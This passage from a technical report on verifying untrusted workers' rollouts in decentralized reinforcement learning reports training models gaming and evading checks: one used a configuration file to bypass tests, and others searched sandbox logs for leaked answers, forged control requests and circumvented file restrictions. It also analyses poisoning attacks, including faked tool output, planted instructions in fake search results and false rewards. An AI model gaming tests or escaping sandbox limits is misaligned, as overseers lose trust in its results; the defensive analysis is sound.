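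A slightly higher temperature rarely changes which token is chosen, so the deviations looked like those between honest workers' GPUs. Cross-entropy did detect this fault, and Token-DiFR detected it on the other two models. Karvonen and colleagues recommend running several tests side by side, which takes little extra work once the validator has the scores. Without shared seeds, they fall back on cross-entropy, although it needs five to ten times as many tokens to detect faults such as quantization.

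A few altered words are harder to detect than a fault that affects the whole text. In the rarest fault tested, the software replaced 1% of the draws with a random choice among the most probable tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, when the choice was between the top two, the ordinary average failed to detect the fault. A version that counted only the largest deviations detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens, which contain about 100 such draws. A six-token phrase inserted into a text of that length would affect far fewer tokens.

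The validator could instead look at individual tokens, such as the false "5" with its deviation of 3.12. In the honest runs of the two smaller models, between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 tokens had a deviation above 3.12. An INTELLECT-2 training step with 6,000 tokens per rollout would contain about 25 million tokens, so honest workers would produce between roughly 250 and 2,500 deviations that large, and punishing a worker for one would be unfair. The validator could discard the affected rollouts without a penalty, but would lose between 6% and 45% of the honest ones. Several large deviations in a row, as an inserted phrase might cause, would be much stronger evidence.

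INTELLECT-2 used a seed only to fix which problems each worker received, not to check tokens. Prime Intellect added a seed-based token check for its next project, in which volunteers' machines generated reasoning texts for a dataset. The launch post, *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025), describes an extended TOPLOC that uses reproducible Gumbel noise and works across GPU types, kernels and ways of splitting the model. After the run, *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reported that the median cost of verification was a twenty-fifth of the cost of inference. It also reported a false-positive rate of 0.000925%, based on 37 slashes in four million samples, which apparently counts every slash as a mistake. Neither post reports what share of cheaters were caught. Prime Intellect promised a paper on the sampling proofs within weeks in the first post, and still listed it as coming soon in the second.

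### Speculative decoding

Some honest workers may want to use speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together. If the large model rejects a token, the software draws a replacement from an adjusted distribution. When done properly, speculative decoding makes generation two to three times as fast without changing the large model's probabilities.

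However, speculative decoding changes how the software uses the random numbers, so an ordinary replay would fail. Karvonen and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, having the worker record whether the software accepted each token, replaced it or drew it as an extra at the end of a batch. The validator would then run both the draft model and the main model and apply the matching rule to each token.

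A worker using speculative decoding could also accept the small draft model's tokens too readily. The large model would have filtered out the worst choices, so the text might pass a probability test even though the draft model wrote most of it. Templar Research lists speculative decoding among the attacks that its checks don't formally rule out.

### Genuine completions, chosen dishonestly

A worker that submits only the completions it prefers, as in the length attack from *Hail to the Thief*, can pass every test described so far. If it chooses its own seeds, it can submit each completion with the seed that produced it, and the replay will match at every token.

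Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability $p$. If the worker makes $n$ attempts for each rollout and submits a correct one whenever it has one, the mean reward rises from $p$ to

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

| Attempts per submitted rollout | Mean reward if $p$ = 0.25 | Mean reward if $p$ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.28 |

With four attempts and $p$ = 0.25, the policy appears to solve 68% of these problems. GRPO then gives each correct completion an advantage of about 0.68 instead of 1.73, so training on these problems slows. With 16 attempts, most groups would contain only correct completions, and the trainer would discard them.

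An attacker would more likely select for something other than the reward. Suppose a habit appears in 5% of completions, whether or not they are correct. In honest groups, the updates for and against the habit roughly cancel. An attacker could instead submit groups in which only correct completions have it. At $p$ = 0.25, one completion in 80 is both correct and has the habit, so collecting three takes about 240 attempts. Those attempts also produce more than enough wrong completions without the habit to fill the rest of a group of 16. The attack takes 15 times as much compute as honest sampling. That would deter a worker that wants to save money, but not necessarily one that wants to change the policy.

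A worker can also save compute by choosing which completions to submit. Suppose half the completions of a problem have 2,000 tokens and half have 10,000, for an average of 6,000. A worker that abandons every attempt still running after 2,000 tokens needs two attempts on average for each rollout it submits, or 4,000 tokens. It saves a third of the work, and every submission is really sampled from the model and ends naturally. But the trainer never receives the long solutions, so the policy can't learn from them.

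A validator could look for such bias by generating its own completions and comparing them with the worker's. This takes a lot of compute. One statistical test that Karvonen and colleagues describe draws about 100 reference completions for each prompt.

### Seeds fixed in advance

Removing the worker's choice of seed takes less work. The organizers can derive the seed from the worker's address, the training step, the prompt and the completion's number within the group. The worker then can't try other seeds to replace a completion it was assigned, and it still has to generate a long completion to its natural end. INTELLECT-2 already selected problems based on the worker's address, the step and the number of files the worker had submitted in that step, so the same rule could have supplied seeds for sampling tokens.

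The worker can still withhold a whole group after seeing it, a case that *Gumbel Substitution* considers. Under INTELLECT-2's rule, a worker that sends nothing doesn't raise the submission count, so it would get the same problems, and with token seeds the same noise, until the next step. Someone who controlled many addresses could get around this by generating a group for each and submitting only those that suited them. To prevent this, the organizers would need to make new addresses hard to obtain or penalize missing submissions, but penalties would also affect honest workers whose machines fail.

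A worker can also exploit the tolerance for rounding. Karvonen and colleagues say that seeds leave a provider "almost no degrees of freedom", but their figures suggest that an attacker has more freedom than that. With Qwen3-8B, about 21% of tokens changed when the seed did. For Gumbel noise, this implies that the second-highest-scoring token comes within 0.1 of the highest at about 0.1 × 21%, or 2%, of positions. A 1,000-token completion has about 20 such near-ties. At any of these, the worker can submit that token instead and let the policy continue from there, which gives a different completion with one small deviation. Honest runs had a deviation above 0.2 about once in 1,000 tokens, so a single swap wouldn't stand out.

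The worker therefore has about 20 alternatives even with a fixed seed, and more if it makes a second swap. Each alternative matches the original rollout up to the swap, so those from early near-ties differ the most. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test this attack. A smaller tolerance would leave fewer alternatives but flag more honest workers. The organizers could avoid this tradeoff by requiring bit-exact kernels, which make a tolerance unnecessary.

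## How can a rollout be tied to the right version of the policy?

The checks so far compare a rollout with the policy, but the policy changes at every training step. The validator has to load the checkpoint the worker claims to have used and check whether the worker really used it. If the worker used an old checkpoint instead, the substitution is hard to detect because the two models are almost the same.

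### Why workers generate with old weights

In synchronous reinforcement learning, the workers generate a batch of rollouts and then wait for the trainer to publish new weights. In asynchronous training, they keep generating while the trainer works on an earlier batch. This keeps the machines busy, but by the time the trainer uses a rollout, the weights that produced it have already been updated. The number of training steps between a rollout's generation and its use is its staleness. In a single cluster with fast connections, staleness can be as low as one step. INTELLECT-2 had to send its weights across the internet, so it trained on rollouts that were two or more steps old.

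INTELLECT-2 makes eight updates per step, so weights that are two steps old are 16 updates behind when the trainer starts training on their rollouts, and 23 behind when it computes the step's last update.

Before the run, Jaghouar and colleagues tested whether such delays harm training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with delays of up to four steps, and its rewards rose just as they did in synchronous training. The main run used a model about 20 times as large, and texts up to 16 times as long as the test's limit of 2,048 tokens.

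Other experiments suggest that the tolerable delay varies. Templar Research trained on rollouts up to eight steps old and got about the same accuracy as with fresh ones, although it compared only one run of each. In *PipelineRL* (2025), Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Training was stable with 32 updates per batch of rollouts and diverged with 64. In *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model learned from rollouts up to ten versions old. With GRPO, its score peaked at 0.665 after three steps and ended at 0.510. With another algorithm and the same maximum delay, it ended at 0.607.

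### What a false version label does to the update

A trainer can correct for stale text with the importance ratio, which is the probability that the current weights give a token divided by the probability that the worker's weights gave it. The ratio has two factors:

$$\frac{p_{\text{now}}}{p_{\text{worker}}} = \frac{p_{\text{now}}}{p_{\text{start}}} \times \frac{p_{\text{start}}}{p_{\text{worker}}}$$

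Here $p_{\text{start}}$ is the probability under the trainer's weights at the start of the training step. INTELLECT-2 uses only the first factor because its trainer replaces vLLM's unstable probabilities with ones computed from its own weights rather than from the worker's older checkpoint.

Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 under the worker's weights, 0.20 at the start of the step and 0.22 now. Dividing the current probability by the worker's gives the full ratio of 2.2, but INTELLECT-2 divides by the probability at the start of the step and gets 1.1. At the first of the eight updates, this ratio is 1 for every token, however old the rollout is. The clip therefore limits how far the policy moves within a step but doesn't account for how far it had already moved since the worker generated the text.

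This also leaves differences between the generation and training software uncorrected. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) found in *INTELLECT-3*, a report on Prime Intellect's next model, that the two programs can give tokens significantly different probabilities even with identical weights, which can crash a run after several days. Their trainer uses the full ratio and ignores any token whose ratio is below 0.5 or above 5. But it takes $p_{\text{worker}}$ from the generation software, which was safe because Prime Intellect ran INTELLECT-3 on its own cluster.

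With untrusted workers, a trainer that wants the full ratio could instead compute $p_{\text{worker}}$ from the checkpoint named in the rollout's label. A false label then gives the wrong ratio. Suppose a worker used version 97 and claimed version 100:

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under version 97 (used) | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Probability under version 100 (claimed) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
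| Probability under the current weights | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Correct ratio | 4 | 0.25 |
| Ratio computed from the label | 2 | 0.5 |

Training has made token A more likely and token B less likely. The false label halves A's weight and doubles B's, so the update depends too much on what the old policy tended to generate.

A worker that reports the probabilities itself could do more damage. If it reports 0.01 for a token that had a probability of 0.20, the ratio becomes 20 times too large. Many trainers limit the ratio for stability, which also limits the effect of a false report. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another language model, describes a range from 0.2 to 5. Within that range, an attacker could still multiply the weight of tokens it wanted to reinforce by up to five. INTELLECT-2 avoids both problems because nothing in its ratio comes from the worker. In that run, a false label could only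 get a rollout past the staleness limit.

### An intact download, a fresh text and the right weights

Three facts could support a worker's claim about its policy version: it received an undamaged file, it wrote the text recently, and it used the right weights to write it. Checking one doesn't establish the others.

**Integrity of the download.** INTELLECT-2's workers compare the SHA-256 checksum of each download with the one the trainer published. If they differ, the worker discards the file and tries the next available checkpoint, because the damaged one would probably be out of date before a second download finished. This protects honest workers from corrupted files but doesn't prove to the validator which model a worker ran, since a worker can repeat the published checksum without having the file, or have the file and run another model.

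Operators can check more on machines they control. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes reinforcement-learning software with an optional test that fills the generation software's memory with random numbers before the first weight transfer. After the transfer, the test compares the weights in memory with the trainer's. Any part that the transfer missed still contains the random numbers and fails the comparison. A validator can't do this with a stranger's machine, because it would have to trust that machine to report its memory accurately.

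A rollout is fresh if the worker generated it after a certain moment. The organizers can prove this by releasing an unpredictable value at that moment and requiring the rollout to depend on it. INTELLECT-2's rule for assigning problems doesn't prove freshness, because it uses the worker's address, the step number and the worker's count of submitted files, all of which the worker can predict. During step 100, a worker could work out its problems for step 200 and answer them with the weights it already had.

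The organizers could close this gap by including the new checkpoint's checksum in the calculation, since workers can't know it before the checkpoint exists. If the seeds for drawing tokens also depended on the checksum, a worker couldn't reuse an older text even for the same problem. But the checksum is public, so a worker could read it without downloading the 62-gigabyte checkpoint and answer the new problems with old weights.

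**Version.** The text has the right version if the claimed weights produced it. Three cases are enough to show that none of these properties implies either of the others:

| Case | Intact download | Fresh text | Right weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker downloads and checks the new checkpoint, then submits answers it generated last week | Yes | No | No |
| The new download is damaged, so the worker answers today's problem with its old checkpoint | No | Yes | No |
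| The download is damaged, so the worker copies the right weights from another worker and answers a predictable problem before the random value appears | No | No | Yes |

The third worker has used the right version, but it had time to generate many answers and pick its favourite.

### Why neighbouring checkpoints look alike

The trainer stores the weights in FP32 and rounds them to bfloat16 for the workers. Miahi and Belilovsky measured how many of the rounded weights change during training. They trained five models from three families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using GRPO on mathematics problems for 400 steps at a learning rate of 0.000003. On average, an update left about 99% of the rounded weights bit-for-bit identical, and every update left over 98% unchanged. Over 98% were also identical between checkpoints up to eight updates apart.

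Nearly every weight moves in FP32, but too little to show after rounding. With Adam, the usual optimizer, a weight typically moves by about the learning rate in each update. Miahi and Belilovsky estimate that a weight of 0.01, about the median in these models, has to move by about 0.00004 to reach the next bfloat16 value. At 0.000003 per update, this takes about 13 updates in the same direction.

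INTELLECT-2 used a learning rate of 0.0000003, a tenth of the rate in these measurements. If it also used an optimizer like Adam, eight updates would typically move a weight by at most 0.0000024, less than the typical limit for one update in the measurements. Its successive checkpoints may therefore also share about 99% of their weights, although the largest model measured was less than a quarter of INTELLECT-2's size.

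The share of changed weights doesn't show how much the output changes. One percent of 32 billion weights is still 320 million, and because the model combines them all, almost every number in a hidden state will shift slightly. Rounding differences between honest machines have the same effect, so the validator has to distinguish shifts caused by changed weights from those caused by rounding.

TOPLOC's limit is 38 mismatched exponents and honest machines produced at most 28, so an old checkpoint that added only a few mismatches would usually pass. Ong and colleagues call slight gradient updates "significantly harder" to detect, and they tested only models that differed far more than neighbouring checkpoints do.

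### Does the grail proof exclude old checkpoints?

Miahi and Belilovsky claim that with the grail proof, the four-byte sketch that Templar Research uses, workers "cannot submit rollouts generated from outdated or modified checkpoints". Their paper also shows that an outdated checkpoint can share over 98% of its weights with the current one.

The support offered for the claim is a figure of about 148 bits of security, but this covers only guessing, and a worker with the previous step's checkpoint doesn't have to guess. Assessing the claim requires knowing how often rollouts from one checkpoint pass as rollouts from the next. Nobody seems to have published that error rate for either the grail proof or TOPLOC.

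Templar Research reports that honest workers almost never fail the check, but a tolerance wide enough to achieve this may also accept a neighbouring checkpoint. Templar's validators also compare the log-probabilities that workers report with those of the correct checkpoint, but this comparison has to tolerate rounding too. In the example from Yuan and colleagues, a change of hardware settings alone moved the probability of "know" from 49.75% to 46.64%, a difference of 0.065 in log-probability. An update could easily change the log-probabilities of most tokens by less than that.

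The organizers could make the missing measurement fairly easily because they have all the checkpoints. They could generate rollouts with policy versions one, two, four and eight steps old on several types of GPU, label them all as current and count how many pass.

### How many tokens are needed to tell two versions apart?

Instead of comparing a rollout only with the claimed version, a validator can ask which of two versions explains it better. For each token $y_t$ it computes

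$$\ell_t = \log\frac{p_{99}(y_t)}{p_{100}(y_t)}.$$

This is positive if version 99 gave the token a higher probability than version 100. It averages a positive number $D$ on text from version 99 and about $-D$ on text from version 100. No published value of $D$ is available for neighbouring checkpoints, so we assume 0.0001 nats (the unit of natural logarithms) per token.

For two very similar distributions, the standard deviation of $\ell_t$ is about $\sqrt{2D}$, or 0.014. This is 140 times the average, so individual tokens say almost nothing. The validator has to add up the values until the trend stands out from the noise. In a sequential test, it stops when the sum reaches $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ in either direction, which gives an error rate of about 1%. The average number of tokens is

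$$N \approx \frac{0.98 \times \ln 99}{D} \approx \frac{4.5}{0.0001} = 45{,}000.$$

The factor 0.98 accounts for the 1% of tests that end at the wrong limit. A test with a token count fixed in advance needs about 108,000 tokens for the same error rate.

One rollout of 6,000 tokens is far too short to identify the policy version. If the validator chose the version that gave the rollout the higher probability, it would be wrong 29% of the time, so it has to pool evidence across each worker's rollouts. To reach a 1% error rate, it needs seven or eight rollouts on average with a sequential test, or 18 with a fixed one. A single INTELLECT-2 group has 16. A 1% error rate is still too high for slashing. To limit false accusations to one in a million, a sequential test would need about 136,000 tokens, or 23 rollouts, from a cheating worker.

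If the assumed gap $D$ were 0.00001, all of these numbers would be ten times as large. The validator's rounding adds noise, which would double the number of tokens needed if it were as large as the variation in $\ell_t$. A worker that used the old version for only half its rollouts would cancel most of the trend in its pooled total.

Longer delays are easier to detect. For small changes, $D$ grows roughly with the square of the distance between the two distributions. If the policy kept moving in the same direction, $D$ would be 16 times as large for a version four steps old as for a version one step old, and the sequential test would need only about 2,800 tokens.

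Known seeds might help tell even neighbouring versions apart. If both versions use the same Gumbel noise, a gap of 0.0001 nats between them means that they choose different tokens at no more than about 1.4% of positions, or 85 in a 6,000-token rollout. At each of these positions, the worker's token is evidence for one version or the other. However, Karvonen and colleagues didn't test neighbouring checkpoints, and they found that honest workers on different hardware already disagree with the validator at 1% to 5% of positions. Bit-exact kernels would remove these disagreements. A worker with the wrong version would then almost certainly produce different bits in its hidden states, even where it chose the same tokens.

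Comparing hidden states also doesn't detect the prefill–decode split. When a new checkpoint arrives, a worker can run the new checkpoint's prefill over completions left over from the old one and submit them as new. Seeds that depend on the new checkpoint's checksum would expose this, because the old tokens wouldn't match the new noise. But a worker could still generate new text with the old weights and then run the same prefill. To catch this, the validator has to examine the tokens as described above.

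### Weights that change in the middle of a rollout

The discussion so far has assumed that a single version of the policy generates each rollout, but many recent systems change the weights during generation. Piché and colleagues call this an in-flight update. The generation software pauses briefly, loads the new weights and continues each unfinished completion. This keeps GPUs from sitting partly idle while the longest completions finish. In their experiments on 128 GPUs, training reached the same rewards about twice as fast as in a conventional run.

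The first tokens of such a rollout are the stalest. If a completion takes ten minutes to write and the trainer makes an update every minute, its first token is about ten updates old at the end, while its last is nearly current. To measure how much this mixture reduces the value of the data, Piché and colleagues used the effective sample size,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{N\sum_i w_i^2},$$

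where $w_i$ are the importance ratios of $N$ samples. It is 1 if all the ratios are equal. Four samples with ratios of 0.25, 1, 1 and 4 have a value of 0.54, so they are worth only about two samples from the current policy. The oldest tokens in PipelineRL lagged further behind than in any of the conventional runs, but its effective sample size was similar to that of a conventional run with eight updates per batch.

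INTELLECT-3 also used in-flight updates, and without them each training step took more than twice as long. Senghaas and colleagues discarded any rollout whose tokens came from more than eight versions of the policy.

To check a rollout that mixes policy versions, a validator needs a version label for each token, or at least a list of the positions where the weights changed. Some systems record less. *StaleFlow* (2026) gives a mixed rollout a single label, the oldest version it tolerates. That is enough to limit staleness, but not to determine which weights to load for each token. The system in *Li²SAO* (2026) stores each token's log-probability when it is generated, which gives the trainer the right importance ratios but relies on the generation software to record the values truthfully.

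The validator also has to know whether the worker kept its KV cache, the stored results for earlier tokens, when the weights were updated mid-rollout. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes keeping the cache, as part of a method that made generation up to four times as fast without hurting accuracy. *NeMo-DCR* (2026) describes discarding it before generation resumes. The two choices produce different hidden states from the same weights and tokens, so an honest worker could fail verification if the validator assumed the wrong one.

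Suppose a worker switches to new weights after 3,000 and 6,000 tokens of a 9,000-token rollout. If the worker kept its cache at each change, the validator can process 3,000 tokens with each version, carrying its own cache forward, for a total of 9,000. If the worker rebuilt its cache at each change, the validator has to process 3,000 tokens with the first version, 6,000 with the second and 9,000 with the third, for a total of 18,000. In both cases, the validator has to load three sets of weights.

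Mixed rollouts also provide less evidence about each version. With the assumed gap of 0.0001 nats, a validator checking a 3,000-token segment would pick the wrong one of two neighbouring versions about 35% of the time. If workers report where the version changes, an attacker can choose those positions to suit the text it wants.

### Strict binding or a tolerance for small lags

There are good reasons to tolerate small lags. Lags of a few steps did no visible harm in the tests by Jaghouar and colleagues and Templar Research, and a validator can hardly detect them. Longer lags are more harmful but also easier to detect. The organizers can also reduce the incentive to keep old weights. Miahi and Belilovsky send workers only the weights that have changed, which reduced the average transfer from 14 gigabytes to 108 megabytes in their live runs with 7-billion-parameter models. A worker then saves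 little bandwidth by skipping an update.

A limit on staleness works only if the version labels are reliable. In *ECHO-2* (2026), a system for spreading rollout generation over many machines, workers label their own rollouts with the policy version, and the trainer discards any that are older than a set limit. The system checks the format of the data but not whether the version number is true. This is reasonable when the operator controls the workers, but a dishonest worker could label any text with the current version number.

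A worker that wants to change the policy can exploit a tolerance for older versions in two ways. If the trainer lets the worker choose any of the last five versions, each prompt and seed has up to five valid completions, and the worker can submit the one it prefers. More seriously, neighbouring checkpoints differ by a small training update, so a fingerprint check loose enough to accept version 99 as version 100 would probably also accept a copy of version 100 that the attacker had fine-tuned by a similar amount. The effect on any one rollout would be slight, but the attacker could repeat it at every step. Templar Research plans to make its probability check tolerate some deviation from the current policy, which would let such an attacker alter its copy further without failing the check.

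The organizers can accept old rollouts without loosening the check. The validator would load the version named in the label and apply the same narrow limits as for the current one. It would have to store several checkpoints, but five of INTELLECT-2's take up only 310 gigabytes, and the relay servers already kept the last five. To keep the worker from choosing the version, a coordinator can assign it before generation starts, as *StaleFlow* does within a trusted system. The trainer would still use a rollout only if its version is within the staleness limit. A copy of the weights that differs from the assigned version by less than one training step could still escape detection in a single rollout, so the validator would have to keep a running total across each worker's rollouts.

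## Who checks the prompt, the environment and the reward?

A worker can sample every token correctly from the current policy and still mislead the trainer by answering an easier problem than the one the organizers assigned or by reporting a false reward. INTELLECT-2's workers drew their own problems and scored their own answers, so the validators had to check both the problems and the scores.

### Fixing the prompt in advance

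The choice of problems has a large effect on training. When Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on an unfiltered set of mathematics problems, its rewards barely improved. Rewards rose significantly once the team kept only the problems that the model had solved in one to four of eight attempts. Workers that picked easy problems would undo this selection. An attacker can also pick problems that suit its attack. Of the four attacks that Blagoev and colleagues tested, only the false-arithmetic attack required this, because it needs problems where 2 and 2 come up naturally.

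INTELLECT-2 removes the choice by deriving the problems from a seed:

$$\text{seed} = \text{address} \times \text{step} + \text{submissions}$$

The address is the worker's ID number on the shared ledger, and the last term is the number of files the worker has already submitted in this step. A worker with the address 7,213 (real addresses are longer) would use the seed 288,520 for its first file in step 40 and 288,521 for its second. The validator draws the problems again from the same seed and rejects the file if they differ from the worker's.

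For a given address, step and count, only one set of problems is valid, so the worker can't swap a hard problem for an easy one. The draw also has to fix the target length in the prompt, which ranged from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens in the main run, because a worker that could choose the length would save compute by always picking 2,000.

However, a worker can predict every number in the formula and influence two of them. An address comes from a random cryptographic key, and a computer can generate millions of keys with very little computation. Suppose one problem in 100 suits an attacker and each file covers one problem. Then one address in 100 starts a given step with a suitable problem, and one in a million does so in each of three given steps. The attacker can find these addresses offline and register only those. Adding the new checkpoint's checksum to the seed would stop the attacker from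 searching far ahead. To stop the search entirely, the organizers would also have to close registration for each step before they publish its checkpoint.

The worker can also influence which problems it answers by skipping steps. It can calculate its first problem for each of the next 100 steps and take part only when that problem suits it. It has less choice within a step, because it must submit valid answers to its first two draws before it can reach the third.

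Templar Research also assigns prompts and has its validators check them. Its pay formula discourages people from using many addresses, because a worker's score is proportional to the fourth power of its share of all rollouts. If a worker with a 20% share splits into two with 10% each, the combined score falls to an eighth, from 0.0016 to 0.0002. This deters anyone who works for the pay, but an attacker who wants to change the policy may accept the loss.

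### What one false reward does to a group

Take a group of four completions, of which only A is correct, and leave the length penalty aside. The table has the advantages that GRPO would calculate from the different rewards a worker could report:

| Report | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: only A is correct | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| B falsely marked correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
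| A falsely marked wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One false success changes all four advantages. The update reinforces B's wrong answer as strongly as A's correct one, and it reinforces A less and penalizes C and D more than it should. A false failure would instead remove the whole group from training.

The effect is largest when every answer is wrong. INTELLECT-2 normally discards such a group, but if a worker marks one of the 16 completions correct, the trainer keeps the group and gives that wrong answer an advantage of 3.87, the highest possible.

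False rewards from one worker can also affect the problems other workers receive. For INTELLECT-3, Senghaas and colleagues sorted problems into easy, normal and hard pools by how often the policy solved them, and drew a controlled number from each. With untrusted workers, false rewards would put problems in the wrong pools.

### Bounds, samples and full recomputation

INTELLECT-2's validators checked that each reported reward and advantage was within set bounds. This check would catch a reward of 1,000, but not a reward of 1 for a wrong answer. The bounds also have to be wide because of the length penalty. A completion of 32,000 tokens with a target of 2,000 loses 9 points, so correctly computed rewards can range from about −9 to 1.

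A validator could narrow down the reward without running the answer checker. It can count the tokens and calculate the length penalty, which leaves only two possible rewards. For a completion 1,000 tokens over its target, they are 0.7 and −0.3. The validator can also recalculate the advantages from the rewards. Otherwise, a worker could report an advantage of 3.87 for all 16 completions in a group, even though their advantages must add up to zero.

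That leaves the question of whether the answer is correct, which the validator can settle only by running the checker again. Templar Research's validators do this for the rollouts they sample. The options compare as follows:

| Check | Work for the organizers | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds only | Almost none | Stops impossible values |
| Recompute a sample | One checker run per sampled rollout | Makes repeated lying risky, but lets unsampled false rewards through |
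| Recompute everything | One checker run per rollout | Stops every reward that differs from the checker's result |

Recomputing every reward is the obvious choice for mathematics, which made up most of INTELLECT-2's problems, because comparing two final answers takes far less compute than the prefill a validator runs to check the fingerprints.

Programming tasks take more work to check because the validator has to run the tests. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's system for running such tasks in sandboxes, which are isolated environments for untrusted code. The system created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks. In three of the four groups of runs, sandboxes cost an estimated 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the GPUs. This includes both the sandboxes in which the model worked and those for grading, so grading every answer a second time should add less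 than that. The second grading could still delay training. In the paper's traces, test execution accounted for 8% to 11% of the time per training step with one test suite and 38% with two.

Sampling has a further weakness in Templar Research's network because the trainer uses rollouts while the validators are still checking them. A failed check leads to a penalty but doesn't keep the false reward out of the update. Templar Research says a trusted worker can therefore cheat for only one training window, and that this didn't destabilize its runs. An attacker trying to insert a behaviour doesn't need to destabilize training, though it would have to get back into the network after each ban.

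A recomputed reward can also differ from the reported one when the worker is honest. Yan and colleagues tested the official solutions to 500 programming tasks under several conditions, and 15 got different verdicts depending on the conditions. Eleven of those changed when the sandbox had no internet access. An organizer that slashed workers for a single mismatch could therefore punish honest ones. Yan and colleagues specify the network access, processor and memory limits, time limit and time zone, and check the sandbox against these settings before grading. They also check that each task's official solution passes and an empty one fails. The empty solution passed on two tasks, so any worker could have earned a genuine reward on them without solving anything.

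Grading on trusted machines means running strangers' code there, so the validators need strong isolation. They also need a clean copy of the tests, because one of Amazon's models used a configuration file to bypass the tests. INTELLECT-2's validators also check that each file has the right format and loads, so that a malformed one can't crash the trainer. Recomputing the reward doesn't catch a poisoned answer that is correct, because that answer still earns the reward.

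### Text that the model didn't write

In an agentic rollout, the model uses tools. A programming task might start with a bug report and a copy of the software. The model writes a command, a program runs it in a sandbox and adds the output to the text, and the model continues. This can repeat for dozens of turns.

The activation and sampling checks can't show whether the tool output is genuine. The validator's prefill includes the recorded tool output, so the hidden states match even if the worker invented that output. A seeded replay has to skip these tokens because they weren't sampled from the policy.

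Suppose the model runs the tests and three fail. The worker replaces the output with "all tests passed", and the model, sampled honestly, writes that the task is finished. The rollout passes the fingerprint and token checks. Regrading the final program would expose the false claim of success, but wouldn't reveal that the worker had invented the test output.

A fake web page gives an attacker even more control. TOPLOC can detect a hidden instruction only if the validator's input lacks it. If the worker puts the instruction in a fake search result, the instruction becomes part of the recorded text, so both machines process it and their hidden states match. Trainers normally exclude tool output from the update, so the policy doesn't learn to write the fake page, but it does learn from its own response to the page.

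A worker that wants to save compute gains little from skipping the tools, because Amazon's figures suggest that the tools cost only a few percent as much as the GPUs. It could save more by faking an early success and skipping the remaining turns. But an attacker that wants to change the policy gains the most, because it can steer the model without altering any token the model writes.

### Running the tools elsewhere

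The organizers can prevent this by running the tools themselves and having the worker only generate text. Several recent training systems already separate these jobs, mainly for efficiency. In INTELLECT-3, a central program ran the environments and scoring, while the inference servers only generated text. *Orchard* (2026) describes a similar program, which sends the text so far to an inference service, extracts the command from the reply, runs it in a sandbox and appends the result to the text.

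*ProRL Agent* (2026) separates training from a rollout service that sets up the sandbox, runs the agent and scores the result. A stranger who operated that whole service would still control the tool output and the reward. A public run would need something closer to *Orchard*'s design, with the organizers running the program that appends the tool results, so that they have their own record of every output. If a worker generated text from an altered version of that record, its fingerprints wouldn't match those from the validator's prefill over the genuine one.

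This arrangement would also make selective submission easier to notice, because each new attempt needs a sandbox from the organizers. It would add some delay. *Orchard* takes 0.28 seconds per command. If sending each command over the internet added 0.1 seconds, a rollout with 50 commands would take five seconds longer.

The sandboxes also need protection from workers. Yan and colleagues found that in an earlier version of Amazon's system, an unrelated program on the same cluster could run commands in other sandboxes. With access to a grading sandbox, the program could have changed the files and the reward. Each sandbox now requires its own access token. In a public run, the organizers would have to keep the grading sandbox's token from the worker.

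The model can interfere too, even when the worker is honest. In *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report that models searched the sandbox's logs for leaked answers and tried to forge requests to the software that controls the sandbox. After DeepSeek restricted access to those files, a model tried to get around the restriction with a low-level file operation and corrupted the file system. DeepSeek therefore keeps its sandboxes on a separate network from its GPU servers, with a single gateway between them. DeepSeek trusts its GPU servers, but a public run would have to guard against both the servers and the sandboxes.

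### Signed tool responses

If workers handle the tool output themselves, the tools can sign it. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a receipt that contains the tool's name, hashes of its input and output, and the time, and is signed with a secret key. The software that runs the tools holds the key, so the model can't invent a tool call. *Verifiability-First Agents* (2025) stores similar receipts in a log for later audits. These designs protect against a dishonest model, but in a public run the worker would control the software that holds the key and could sign false receipts.

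The key that signs receipts therefore has to stay with the tool's operator. The operator should also use public-key signatures, as in *Epistemic Guard* (2026), because with a shared secret key anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one.

The signature also has to cover the session, as well as the command and its output. Suppose a worker runs the tests on a correct program in one session, gets a genuine "all tests passed", and copies the receipt into another session where the program is wrong. The command is the same in both, so the input hash still matches. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) describes a signature for model providers' replies that covers the session, the turn, and hashes of the request and response. Signing tool results the same way would expose the copied receipt, because it would name the wrong session.

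A signature proves where the output came from, but the output can still be wrong. Yan and colleagues found that an earlier version of their software could report a failed command as successful, and that false report would still have had a valid signature.

### Replaying the session

A validator can instead restore the original environment, rerun the recorded commands and compare the outputs. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes saving a snapshot of each task's environment before training, then starting new sandboxes from it in seconds.

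Replay takes much less time than the original session because the sandbox doesn't have to wait for the model to generate commands. In Amazon's traces, sandboxes spent 74% to 91% of their lifetime waiting for the model, so a replay would need only the remaining 9% to 26%. Together with the estimate for sandbox costs, this suggests that replaying every session would cost at most about 1% as much as the GPUs.

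The validator has to rerun the logged commands to verify their outputs. DeepSeek used to recover interrupted rollouts from a command log, reusing the recorded results because running some commands twice would have had unwanted side effects. That works for recovery, but if a worker had written the log, reusing its results would reproduce any false output. A validator avoids the side effects by starting from a fresh snapshot.

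Even then, honest outputs can differ in details such as times, process numbers and temporary file names. The validator could ignore these details or compare only test results, but an attacker could then hide text in the parts it ignores. Live web pages are harder to check because they may change before the validator sees them. The organizers would have to fetch pages through their own server and keep copies, or limit the model to a saved collection of pages.

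## How many rollouts have to be audited?

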